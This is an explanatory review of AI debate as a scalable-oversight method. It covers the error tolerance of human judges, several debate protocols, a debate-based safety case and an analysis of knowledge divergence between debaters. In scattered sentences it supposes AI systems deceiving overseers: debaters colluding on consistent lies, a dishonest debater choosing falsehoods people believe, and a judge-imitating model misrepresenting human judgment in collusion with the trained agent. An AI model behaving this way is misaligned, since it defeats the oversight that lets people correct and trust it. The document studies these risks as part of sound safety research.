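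However, Alice also loses some debates in which her claim is true. In the second row, even if the bridge passed six tests, Bob can overwrite three of those answers. A win for Alice is therefore strong evidence that her claim is true, but she may lose only because her argument was fragile.

Bob cannot write out his full list of flagged questions, because it would have to cover every question the debate might reach. Irving instead freezes a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. The debaters ask Cliff whether to flag each question, then reset him so earlier questions cannot influence his later choices. Developers can test whether Cliff respects the limit by showing him random questions and counting his flags, which requires no human answers.

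But Cliff has to work out in advance which questions will matter many steps later. Irving did not know how to let Bob make these choices gradually, partly because different lines of argument can lead to the same question. He expected some form of the guarantee to hold for debaters with limited computing power, but was not confident.

### Which questions, and how many errors?

The limit ε has no clear meaning until we specify which questions it covers. These could be the questions people normally answer or the ones trained debaters ask them. The two sets may be very different, because debaters can learn to steer towards unusual questions.

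Suppose people are wrong on 1,000 of a million equally common questions, an error rate of 0.1%. Trained debaters reach only 2,000 of the million, but these include all 1,000 errors, so the error rate in debates is 50%. A developer allows for twice the normal error rate by setting ε at 0.2%. If ε is a share of the million questions, Bob can overwrite 2,000 answers, enough to control every question in the debates, so Alice can never win. If ε is a share of the 2,000 questions that debates reach, he can overwrite only four answers, far too few to correct the errors.

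Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, so they know the second distribution, but they may not know the first. In either case, the claim that people are right on all but a fraction ε of the questions is still an assumption.

An example with computer programs suggests that the rule could be restrictive. Suppose the human is replaced by an oracle that knows whether any program will eventually stop, and ε refers to a random choice among all programs. The answers that bear on one particular program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overwrite them all. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. This assumes that Bob chooses his flags after seeing the claim, as he does in the version with Cliff.

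Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI alignment, asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that developers could sometimes get more accurate answers by giving larger, more expert teams more time, and use those answers to estimate the error rate. They would also need to know the distribution of questions. His other suggestion, which he admitted was "not amazing", was to raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly.

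Neither reply fully answers the objection. Expert teams can expose mistakes caused by haste or ignorance, but not misconceptions that the experts share. Raising ε until progress stops measures how many errors people can make before arguments stop being useful. It doesn't measure how many errors people actually make, so it can't show whether they exceed that limit.

### Learning from wrong verdicts

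A debate rule may guarantee that the best strategies are honest, but debaters still have to learn those strategies. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how many wrong answers debaters give while learning. In each round, they receive a question, propose a yes-or-no answer, argue for and against it, and hear the verdict but not the correct answer. They know a set of possible judges that includes the real one, but not which judge it is.

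Lechner and colleagues allow up to k verdicts to be wrong. Let d be the lowest limit on wrong answers that debaters can guarantee with a non-random strategy when all verdicts are reliable. The researchers prove that for every d, there is a set of possible judges for which every strategy leads to at least a constant multiple of kd wrong answers. They also prove that for any set of judges with a finite d, a randomised strategy gives at most 16kd wrong answers on average.

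By comparison, a learner who sees the correct answer after every round, except for k rounds where the answer shown is false, can keep its mistakes close to k in the long run. If 1% of the feedback is false, its error rate approaches 1%. For debaters with a d of 10, the error rate could stay at some fixed multiple of 10%, although the theorem does not specify the multiple.

One of their examples helps explain the difference. Every question has the same correct answer, but the debaters do not know whether it is yes or no. They can argue each question in four ways, three of which lead the judge to the right answer and one to the wrong one. The misleading way varies unpredictably between questions. If the judge applies the rules correctly, verdicts are right three quarters of the time, and the debaters can learn the answer after fewer than nine mistakes on average.

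Now suppose that the judge gives the wrong answer in a random third of the rounds, whatever the debaters argue. Verdicts are then right with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so they carry no information. Over 3k such rounds, about k are corrupted, and the debaters, who can only guess, make about 1.5k mistakes. If a learner saw the answers directly, half would have to be false to make them uninformative, so k false answers would cover only about 2k rounds and cause about k mistakes.

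In this example, random errors average out if they affect fewer than a third of the rounds, because most verdicts are still right. Seeing the answers directly would raise that threshold to one half. Debate tolerates fewer errors here because some arguments mislead even a judge who follows the rules correctly.

The theorems on wrong verdicts apply to debaters who cooperate to learn what the judge will accept, not to opponents who each want to win. The lower limit on mistakes is a worst case for specially constructed sets of judges, so it does not predict how many mistakes an actual model would make. But making the debaters compete would not necessarily help. In another example, where no verdicts are wrong, cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while opponents who each minimise their own avoidable losses can be wrong half the time.

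### Arguments that do not depend on every step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) introduces a protocol for obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the false step. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The protocol gives an answer only when the argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion does not change when these probabilities change slightly.

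*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and states whether each is true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, she loses. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with better odds for those that matter more to the conclusion, and Alice splits that one. After a fixed number of splits, a person checks the last claim.

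For example, Alice says that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption. If she says 66 do and her conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers do not support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one. If she says only 50 do, a single wrong paper is enough to make her conclusion false, and Bob's chance of picking it falls to one in 50. The sensitivity, ρ, is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second, so a limit between these values would allow the first argument and reject the second.

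If the sensitivity is at most ρ at each of d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, this is one in 64, so 200 repetitions would catch a false claim at least 95% of the time. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that can use people only by asking them questions needs a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to ρᵈ.

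The new protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. On every individual question, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

Both protocols limit the effect of errors in the smaller claims but assume that the final human answer is correct. Repetition makes this assumption matter more. Suppose people wrongly reject 1% of the true claims they check, independently each time. An honest Alice would then fail at least one of the 200 checks about 87% of the time. Rejecting her after any failure is therefore practical only if human error is much rarer than one in ρᵈ.

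Developers could instead count how many checks Alice fails. If people never accepted a false claim, an honest Alice would fail 1% of her checks and a dishonest one about 2.5%. Telling these rates apart with 95% reliability would take roughly 700 checks. But Alice writes the smaller claims, so a dishonest Alice could choose false ones that people believe, and more checks would not expose her.

### How little the judge has to read

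*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by the number of bits (0s or 1s) they must read. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob points to one he considers wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, the two inputs to that step and its result. For a calculation with s simple steps, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which is about 23 for a million steps.

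More generally, they prove that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read does not reduce this number much.

These figures depend on the judge reading and applying every bit correctly. A judge with an independent 1% chance of misreading each of 23 bits would read all of them correctly only 79% of the time. Reading so few bits saves time but leaves no spare information that might reveal a mistake. The count also leaves out the effort of understanding a step, and Alice still has to write out the whole calculation.

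### Checks that people sometimes get wrong

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* accounts for wrong verdicts in its guarantees. Its model has a single AI system and no opposing debater. A person checks parts of the system's answer, rejects the answer if any check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. A false claim fails when the person does the check correctly and the check catches it, which has probability at least c(1 − q), so it passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). Each extra check reduces the chance of accepting a false claim but gives the person another opportunity to reject a true one by mistake.

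The table below applies these formulas to checks of different strength, using enough checks to keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%. It assumes the AI system always answers the person's questions adequately.

| Chance that a correct check catches a false claim | Chance that the person checks correctly | Checks needed | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 5 | 95% |
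| 50% | 95% | 5 | 77% |
| 10% | 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 10% | 95% | 31 | 20% |

Human error matters far more when each check is weak, because a true claim has to pass many of them. Smaller checks can still be better if people do them much more reliably. In one example, a person checks a matrix product by multiplying the matrices and gets this right 93.8% of the time, so the chance of accepting a false product could be as high as 6.2%. Five short randomised checks lower that maximum to 3.3% and still accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. These figures come from assumptions about mental effort, not from measurements of people.

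The guarantee also requires c to hold no matter what the AI system says. If a dishonest system can word its answers so that people always get a particular check wrong, c is zero for that check, and passing it is no evidence. The model therefore covers systematic errors only if someone has already found a limit on how often people make them.

### What the debate safety case assumes about people

A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a given setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and is trained with prover-estimator debate. They do not think current techniques could support a strong argument of this kind, and they expect human judgment to be one of the hardest parts.

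One of the main assumptions Buhl and colleagues make is "good human input", which means that human answers, or a model's predictions of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions the judge must answer in debates. They expect random errors to average out over training, so they require limits only on systematic error. People's answers must not differ too much from the truth, and the model's predictions must not differ too much from people's answers.

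To support the first limit, developers could hold trial debates on mathematics and compare people's answers with the known ones. But people may make different errors on questions without known answers. Developers could look for familiar biases there but might miss others. For the second limit, the main worry is that the imitating model might misrepresent human judgment on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the agent being trained. Developers might have to show that it can't deceive them in this way.

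Buhl and colleagues also do not know what level of systematic error would be low enough. The formal results suggest that the tolerable error rate differs between protocols, because it depends on how many human answers a verdict relies on and how easily one wrong answer can change the verdict.

The safety case reduces the demands on judges in other ways. It leaves out questions about values, where moral and emotional bias is more likely, although judges can still make errors of reasoning. It also allows the agent to make some mistakes. The agent works in an isolated data centre that developers reset after each task, and they continue debate training while the agent is in use. These measures are meant to prevent a small number of bad actions from causing serious harm, even if each one were as harmful as the setting allowed.

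Buhl and colleagues suggest that better protocols might let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Irving's overwriting rule is one way to do this. To set the rule's limit, developers would still have to estimate how often people are wrong on the questions trained debaters choose to ask.

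## Knowledge divergence and the value of debate under a perfect judge

Most theorists of debate assume the debaters are equally powerful and study what a limited judge can learn from them. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, asks how much the debaters' knowledge must differ before debate is worth running. Young assumes a judge who scores every answer perfectly, so any benefit must come from knowledge divergence, which is what one debater knows and the other does not. This differs from the information gap between the debaters and the judge, which the experiments with hidden stories created on purpose.

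Young compares debate with RLAIF, in which a single model improves its answers by checking them against written principles. Debate has an advantage if two models can reach a better answer together than either could alone with RLAIF.

### Knowledge as directions in space

Suppose a hospital wants advice on sharing patients' scans with a research company. Models A and B have the same general knowledge, but A also has a specialist's knowledge of medicine and B has a specialist's knowledge of law. Young represents each possible answer as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. This example needs only three dimensions, general knowledge, medicine and law, which are at right angles to one another. A can write any answer in the plane of general knowledge and medicine, and B can write any answer in the plane of general knowledge and law. These planes are subspaces, which are lines, planes or their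 higher-dimensional equivalents that pass through the origin.

Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between an arrow in one subspace and an arrow in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between arrows at right angles to those already used, and the process ends when no directions remain. In the hospital example, both planes contain the general-knowledge direction, so the first angle is 0°. The second is the 90° angle between medicine and law. The angles are all 0° when two models have identical knowledge and all 90° when they have nothing in common.

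The preference direction, w, is an arrow of length one that points towards better answers. An answer's score, K, is how far its arrow extends along w. The score is therefore linear, so adding two arrows adds their scores. Young's formulas also require every answer's arrow to have length one, since otherwise a model could raise its score without limit by using longer arrows.

A's best possible score, K\*\_A, is then the length of w's projection onto A's subspace, and K\*\_B is the same for B. If the hospital needs medicine and law equally, w lies halfway between those two directions, and each model can score at most 1/√2, or about 0.71, out of 1.

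### What a second model can add

Young assumes that debate can reach any answer that combines arrows from both subspaces. Let A be the better model, or either one if they are equally good. The shadow of w on the combined space has two parts. One lies inside A's subspace and has length K\*\_A. The other is at right angles to it and requires B's knowledge. Its length is the private information value, η. By Pythagoras' theorem, the best joint score is √(K\*\_A² + η²), so the debate advantage is

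Δ = √(K\*\_A² + η²) − K\*\_A.

If K\*\_A is 0.8 and η is 0.2, the joint score is about 0.825 and the advantage only about 0.025. If both are 0.6, the joint score is about 0.849 and the advantage about 0.249. In the hospital example both are 0.71, so the joint score is 1 and the advantage about 0.29.

When η is much smaller than K\*\_A, the advantage is roughly η²/(2K\*\_A), so halving η cuts it to a quarter. When η is much larger, the advantage is nearly as large as η itself. The formula has no jump between the two, as the values for K\*\_A = 0.6 show, although Young calls the change a phase transition, a term that usually refers to an abrupt change.

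| η | Debate advantage |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 0.032 |
| 0.4 | 0.121 |
| 0.6 | 0.249 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 |

The table stops at 0.8 because the joint score cannot exceed 1. There is no fixed value of η at which debate becomes worthwhile, so a developer would have to weigh the advantage against the cost of running a second model.

The same formula gives the benefit of each further debater. If the first model scores 0.6 and each new one has an η of 0.4 relative to all earlier ones, the next three add about 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09. Young's rule is to stop adding debaters when the next gain is smaller than the cost of another debater.

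### Limits on the gain

Under the formula, debate can improve on the better model, A, by at most about 41%, so the formula does not support Young's claim that the "debate advantage grows without bound" as models become complementary. If the two subspaces are entirely at right angles, everything B knows is new to A, so η equals K\*\_B. Because A is the better model, η cannot exceed K\*\_A, and the joint score is at most √2 times K\*\_A.

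The claim comes from a special case in which all the principal angles equal θ and w is equally aligned with every principal direction of both models. In this case, η = K\*\_A × tan(θ/2). Since θ is at most 90°, tan(θ/2) is at most 1, so the same limit applies.

| Angle between the models | Gain over the better model |
|---|---|
| 10° | 0.4% |
| 30° | 3.5% |
| 60° | 15.5% |
| 90° | 41.4% |

Young calls debate essential when η is much larger than K\*\_A, but this requires an odd arrangement. Suppose each model's subspace is a single line, the lines are 5° apart, and w lies in the plane they span, nearly at right angles to both. A can score 0.17 and B 0.09, while the joint score is 1, so the debate advantage is 0.83. To write that answer, the models would have to stretch two almost identical vectors to more than 11 times their length and subtract one from the other. It is hard to see what this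 would mean in an actual debate.

The example also contradicts Young's conclusion that the advantage vanishes as models become more alike. The conclusion holds when w is equally aligned with both models, as in the table, but the formula can give two very similar models a large advantage if their small difference points towards better answers.

### Does debate pool what the models know?

The formula assumes that debate combines the two models' knowledge, but Young does not derive this from how the debaters play. Young justifies it by saying that at equilibrium, when neither debater can do better by changing strategy, debate can reach any output "representable in either model's subspace". But an answer that one of the models could write alone cannot beat the better model's best answer, so on this reading the advantage would always be zero. The formula also counts combined answers that neither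 model could write alone, and debate would need some way to produce them.

In the original design, the judge only picks a winner. Irving and colleagues warned that many judgments require several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. They suggested that one debater could summarise all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. This works well when the considerations are additive, as under Young's linear score. However, the debater writing the summary would need the evidence only its opponent has.

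A debater might learn that evidence during the debate. In an extension of the model, B reveals the most useful direction in its private knowledge each round, and A absorbs it. Young proves that A can write the best joint answer alone after at most as many rounds as there are nonzero principal angles. If B withholds useful knowledge, the transfer slows or stops. Young therefore predicts that longer debates will help models with very different training data. But the rule lets B choose any private direction, including the one that contains everything useful, so a cooperative B could finish in one round. Longer debates would help only if something limited how much B could reveal per round.

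Jiang and colleagues' experiment on resolving disagreements gives some idea of how much knowledge debate can fail to pool. In every debate, one of the two models started with the right answer, so perfect pooling would have scored 100%, but debate scored 49%. Weak judging probably explains much of the shortfall.

Young describes the debate advantage as a ceiling that trained debaters may not reach. The formula cannot show how close they come in practice.

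### Shared, one-sided and compositional knowledge

Young distinguishes three regimes. With shared knowledge, η is zero and debate adds nothing. With one-sided knowledge, one debater knows a better answer that the other does not. With compositional knowledge, the best answer requires knowledge from both debaters.

The one-sided regime does not fit the formula. If A can write the best answer alone, K\*\_A already equals the joint score, so the debate advantage is zero. Young's example of this regime has the same geometry as the hospital question, where the best answer needs medicine and law equally. In Young's proposition, A reveals the best answer, but A cannot write it without B's knowledge of law, so the example belongs in the compositional regime.

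If the hospital's question were purely medical, A could score 1 and B 0, so debate would have no advantage by Young's measure. Debate could still help someone who did not know which model to trust. The measure leaves out this benefit because it compares debate with the better model, as if the developer already knew which model that was.

This matters for Young's suggestion that debate could help with eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows. A second model with independent knowledge might force the first to reveal its own, because the first could lose the debate by withholding it. That may be true, but η would not measure the benefit if the first model could already write the best answer alone.

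For the compositional regime, Young replaces the linear score with the lower of two marks. A's knowledge can earn only one of the marks and B's only the other, so each model scores zero alone. Together they get a positive score if A writes its part and B adds the rest. But B is then finishing A's answer, which is closer to writing together than to debating.

### Models trained on the same data

When two models have the same subspace, every principal angle is zero, and debate and RLAIF have the same best score. Young summarises this as an equivalence between the two methods for models with identical training data. This summary goes further than the proof because, as Young acknowledges elsewhere in the paper, random differences between training runs also produce angles above zero, so two models trained on the same texts may still have slightly different subspaces. The result applies most clearly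 to two copies of one model.

Young concludes that debate loses its advantage when the debaters are copies, as Irving and colleagues recommended. They recommended copies because a debater much stronger than its opponent might tell lies the opponent cannot refute. They also suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it works, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. They expected this to bring debaters closer to perfect play, but it would also remove most of the private knowledge that Young considers essential.

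The two views conflict only if debate is meant to pool knowledge. Irving and colleagues mainly wanted the debaters to expose each other's errors. A copy of the same model can do that, as the critics in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* did for some of the judges.

Kenton and colleagues also used a single model as both solver and critic, and debate still did slightly better than RLAIF. This is consistent with Young's theorem, because the theorem assumes a perfect judge and their solver could exploit its judge. In preliminary runs, critics that did not train alongside the solver did no better than RLAIF. Training the critic alongside the solver may therefore matter more than using a separate model.

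### When the incentive to win prevents sharing

Competition might stop two models from writing a better answer together, even if they could. Young models this as a game in which each debater either contributes its private knowledge or argues strategically for its own position. The joint answer scores R if both contribute, P if both argue strategically, and S if only one contributes, where R > P > S. Each debater's reward is the joint score, plus a bonus λ if it argues strategically. Debater A chooses first, and debater B sees A's choice before making its own.

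Take R = 1, P = 0.7 and S = 0.2. The outcome depends on the bonus as follows.

| Bonus λ | A's reward if both contribute | A's reward if both argue strategically | What they do | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Both contribute | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Both argue strategically | 0.7 |

The threshold is R − P, or 0.3. This change is abrupt, unlike the gradual effect of η. With a bonus between 0.3 and 0.8, B would contribute if A did, but A earns more by arguing strategically, and B then does the same.

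However, Young's debaters both gain when the joint answer improves, and both collect the bonus if they both argue strategically, unlike in the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed. Debaters in a zero-sum game have no shared interest in a better answer, so the threshold does not apply. The result is more relevant to training that rewards debaters partly for a good joint answer and partly for competing.

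Young suggests that combining knowledge may require weaker competition or a cooperative protocol. But when Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters if both seemed honest, they worried that the debaters would collude on lies that sounded consistent.

### How different are current models?

Young's analysis contains no experiments. For empirical support, Young cites *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), which measures how often language models make the same mistakes. Its measure, CAPA, compares the observed agreement between models with what independent models of the same accuracy would show, because two accurate models often agree just by being right. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. CAPA also accounts for the probabilities a model gives each option, and it counts two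 different wrong answers as a disagreement.

A simplified version of the similarity measure that records only right and wrong answers shows why shared mistakes matter for debate. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would match on 68%. If they actually match on 84%, which is halfway between 68% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5.

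| Similarity | Questions at least one model gets right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 1 | 80% |

Even perfectly pooling the two models' answers could not exceed the figures on the right. The more their mistakes overlap, the less a second model can add.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They grouped the models by accuracy and measured each one's similarity to models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, debates between leading models may pool less knowledge than we would expect from models built by different companies.

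Another experiment came closer to testing whether knowledge can pass between models. Goel and colleagues trained larger "student" models on answers from smaller "supervisors", using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. Students improved more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. Training raised the students' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, about half the possible gain, since Goel and colleagues estimated that students could have reached 89.2% by making full use of their own abilities and the supervisor's knowledge.

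They also had nine language models judge 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions, without giving the judges an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). This evidence concerns similarity between a judge and the model it judges, not Young's divergence between debaters.

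The support for Young's theory is indirect. Goel and colleagues did not test debate, which they list as future work. Their results are correlations, and they measured similarity in models' answers, whereas Young's angles describe internal representations. Two models could represent a subject differently and still make the same mistakes about it.

Later studies also found that models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among those with the same developer or base architecture. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier work. Some correlation is unavoidable for both people and models, because a surprising event makes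 every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Young also claims that no current work studies debate between models with different knowledge, but this is too strong because the experiment by Jiang and colleagues used pairs of different models. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of debate among AI agents, reports that 27.8% of set-ups mixed different models and 81.5% used copies of one model, with some counted in both groups. It cites a system for detecting misinformation that worked better with a mix of models. But running a debate between different models is not enough to test Young's formula, because researchers would also need to estimate η.

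To do so, they would have to place both models' answers in a common space and find the direction w that represents better answers. Young notes that for models with different architectures, the method of aligning their representations could distort the angles. The analysis applies most directly to models fine-tuned from the same base on different subjects, such as medicine and law. Those models are easier to compare, but their shared base probably gives them many of the same errors.

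## Adding judge quality to the analysis of knowledge divergence

Young's formula for the value of debate assumes that the judge scores every answer perfectly. Young lists this assumption as a limitation and suggests how an imperfect judge might affect each regime. If the debaters share all the relevant knowledge, noise in the verdict should not matter, because debate and RLAIF arrive at the same answer. If only one debater knows the better answer, a noisy judge may fail to recognise it. If the best answer combines what both debaters know, they may write it and the judge may still reject it. Young leaves adding judge quality to the model to later work.

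The three extensions below are simple illustrations of how to add judge quality, not published results. They keep Young's geometry, in which K\*\_A is the better model's best score alone and Δ is the debate advantage. Each weakens the judge in a different way.

### Judges who sometimes pick the worse answer

Suppose a debate ends with two answers, the best joint answer and one that scores ℓ less than A could have scored alone. The judge picks the joint answer with probability q. Debate's average score is then

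q(K\*\_A + Δ) + (1 − q)(K\*\_A − ℓ),

which is higher than K\*\_A only if q > ℓ/(ℓ + Δ). The table shows how accurate the judge has to be for two debate advantages from Young's formula, 0.025 (where K\*\_A is 0.8 and η is 0.2) and 0.249 (where both are 0.6).

| Cost of a wrong choice, ℓ | q needed if Δ = 0.025 | q needed if Δ = 0.249 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

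Debate between similar models therefore needs the most accurate judges, because a small gain cannot make up for many mistakes. When η is small, the highest judge error rate at which debate still gives a net benefit is about η²/(2K\*\_Aℓ), so halving η cuts that rate to roughly a quarter. A panel could improve accuracy. If seven independent judges are each right 75% of the time, their majority vote is right 93% of the time, which is just enough for debate to give a net benefit at the smaller advantage when ℓ is 0.3. The panel loses this gain in accuracy if the judges share a misconception.

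These thresholds assume that A always finds its own best answer when it works alone. If A's self-checking succeeds only 90% of the time and otherwise produces the same worse answer, the thresholds for ℓ = 0.3 fall to 0.83 and 0.49, because the alternative to debate now also makes mistakes.

Jiang and colleagues include a similar q, the chance that a judge picks the correct one of two competing answers, in their published model of debate and disagreement resolution. They assume that q is one half for a judge with no skill and never falls as skill rises. In their experiment, exactly one of the two debating models was right on each question, so debate was worthwhile only if the judge picked the correct answer more often than the better model gave it alone. This happened in two of the 12 combinations of models, questions and judge, both times with GPT-4o-mini judging graduate-level science questions.

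In seven of the 12 combinations, judges were right less than half the time after a debate, and in the worst case 33% of the time. They may sometimes have chosen an answer that neither model defended. Still, such low accuracy casts doubt on the assumption that an unskilled judge does no worse than a coin toss.

### Judges who undervalue what one debater knows

A judge may also recognise good answers in general but underweight one kind of knowledge. Let w = 0.8e₁ + 0.6e₂, where e₁ is medicine, which only A knows, and e₂ is law, which only B knows. A can score 0.80 alone, and the best joint answer scores 1.

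Suppose the judge gives law half its due weight. The judge's favourite answer then points along 0.8e₁ + 0.3e₂. Scaled to length one, it is about 0.94e₁ + 0.35e₂, and its true score is about 0.96. Debate keeps about four-fifths of its advantage even though the judge ignores half the value of B's knowledge. The loss is small because the score depends on the cosine of the angle between the answer and w, and the cosine changes slowly when the angle is small.

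| Weight on law, as a multiple of its due weight | True score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.94 |
| 4.6 | 0.80 |

If the judge gives B's knowledge too little weight, debate becomes less useful but never worse than A alone, unless the judge counts that knowledge against an answer. Giving it too much weight does harm only when the weight is more than about 4.6 times what it should be.

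This result assumes that the debaters can keep adjusting their answer until it suits the judge. A judge who can only choose between A's best answer and the ideal joint answer is in a weaker position. The joint answer's true score is 1.00 and A's is 0.80, but a judge who gives law half its due weight scores them 0.82 and 0.80. A judge who gives law less than 44% of its due weight prefers A's answer.

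A judge can easily miss such a small apparent lead. If the comparison has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, a judge who weighs law correctly picks the joint answer 98% of the time, but one who gives law half its proper weight picks it only 58% of the time. Undervaluing one debater's knowledge can therefore greatly reduce q.

### Judges who like something irrelevant

Now suppose B can also vary its answer along a direction e₃ that doesn't affect the answer's quality, such as impressive legal jargon. The judge likes it, so the judge's criterion rotates by an angle φ from w to cos φ · w + sin φ · e₃. Debaters who want to win will move towards the answer that this criterion favours, which has a true score of cos φ.

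The score is 0.98 at 10°, 0.87 at 30° and 0.71 at 45°. Beyond about 37°, debate scores lower than the 0.80 A gets alone. At that angle, the judge gives jargon three-quarters as much weight as everything that matters. The judge's own score for the winning answer is 1 at every angle, so it doesn't show the decline.

This kind of bias can do harm even when η is zero. Suppose the question needs only general knowledge, which both models have, so either can score 1 alone. B also knows the jargon, but A does not. Debate again scores cos φ, so with any tilt it scores lower than A alone. At 30° the loss is 0.13.

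This qualifies Young's remark that noise is irrelevant when the debaters share the relevant knowledge. The remark holds for a judge who chooses at random between two equally good answers, but a judge's consistent preference changes which answers the debaters offer. Young defines the shared regime by η = 0, which allows the debaters to differ in ways that do not matter to a perfect judge. If their subspaces were identical, A would know the jargon too, and training A alone on the same judge's approval would cause the same problem.

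In Young's account of longer debates, a debater can withhold useful knowledge by revealing only irrelevant directions. These earn nothing from a perfect judge, but they help the debater win if the judge likes e₃, which gives it a new reason to withhold. The calculation assumes that A cannot talk the judge out of this preference. An opponent who can show that the jargon is irrelevant would reduce the harm.

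### Why q may fall as divergence grows

The formula for wrong choices treats q and Δ as independent, but the same difference in knowledge may affect both. In the hospital example, A knows no law, so A may not notice if B invents a legal requirement, and the judge then hears the falsehood unchallenged. The judge also has to weigh arguments from two specialist subjects and may undervalue one.

Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, prove a related result about debaters who cannot see each other's options. In their example, a politician asks two economists whether minimum wage rises have tended to accompany higher or lower productivity. One economist has 32 true examples, the other has eight, and each submits four. The politician can check the examples but does not know who had more to choose from. The economist with 32 examples can make 35,960 different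 submissions, and the other can make 70.

If both economists know all the examples, the politician can use this difference. The politician randomly marks some possible submissions in advance, promises to favour them over unmarked ones, and fixes a random winner for every pair of marked ones. The economist with more examples can see which marked submissions the opponent has and almost always has one that beats them all. Such a rule picks the right economist more than 99.99% of the time.

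If the economists cannot see each other's examples, the politician can instead rank every possible submission at random and favour whichever ranks higher. The wrong economist then wins about 0.2% of the time, at least 50 times as often as under the first rule. More generally, let r be the ratio between the two sides' numbers of options. The judge's lowest possible error falls faster than any power of 1/r when the debaters know each other's options, but in some cases only in proportion to 1/r when they do not.

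This supports the idea that private knowledge makes judging harder, but it does not measure the effect on human judges. Heckett and Conitzer's judge checks every argument without error and commits to a rule covering millions of possible submissions, which no human judge could apply unaided. Hiding one's arguments is also not quite the same as knowing different things.

Divergence could also make judging easier. A critic with different training might notice mistakes that a copy would share. It might then meet the requirement in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the critic be better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, even where a copy would not.

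The direction and size of the effect matter a great deal. The next table gives debate's average gain over A alone when K\*\_A is 0.6 and ℓ is 0.3. In every column, q is 0.95 at η = 0. As η rises to 0.6, q stays at 0.95 or falls steadily to 0.65 or 0.50, depending on the column.

| η | q stays at 0.95 | q falls to 0.65 | q falls to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.016 | −0.017 | −0.034 |
| 0.4 | +0.100 | +0.016 | −0.026 |
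| 0.6 | +0.221 | +0.057 | −0.026 |

In the last column, each debater knows more and more that the other doesn't, but debate is never worthwhile. A developer who measured only how different two models were could not tell which column applied.

### Separating sensitivity from bias

A single accuracy figure such as q also doesn't show why a judge is wrong. Signal detection theory, from the study of perception, separates two causes of error. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a judge tells two cases apart. The criterion, c, measures how readily the judge gives one response rather than the other, whatever the truth.

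Let H be the share of debates a judge awards to the first speaker when that speaker is right, and F the share when that speaker is wrong. Then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A judge who guesses has a d′ of zero. A negative c means the judge favors the first speaker.

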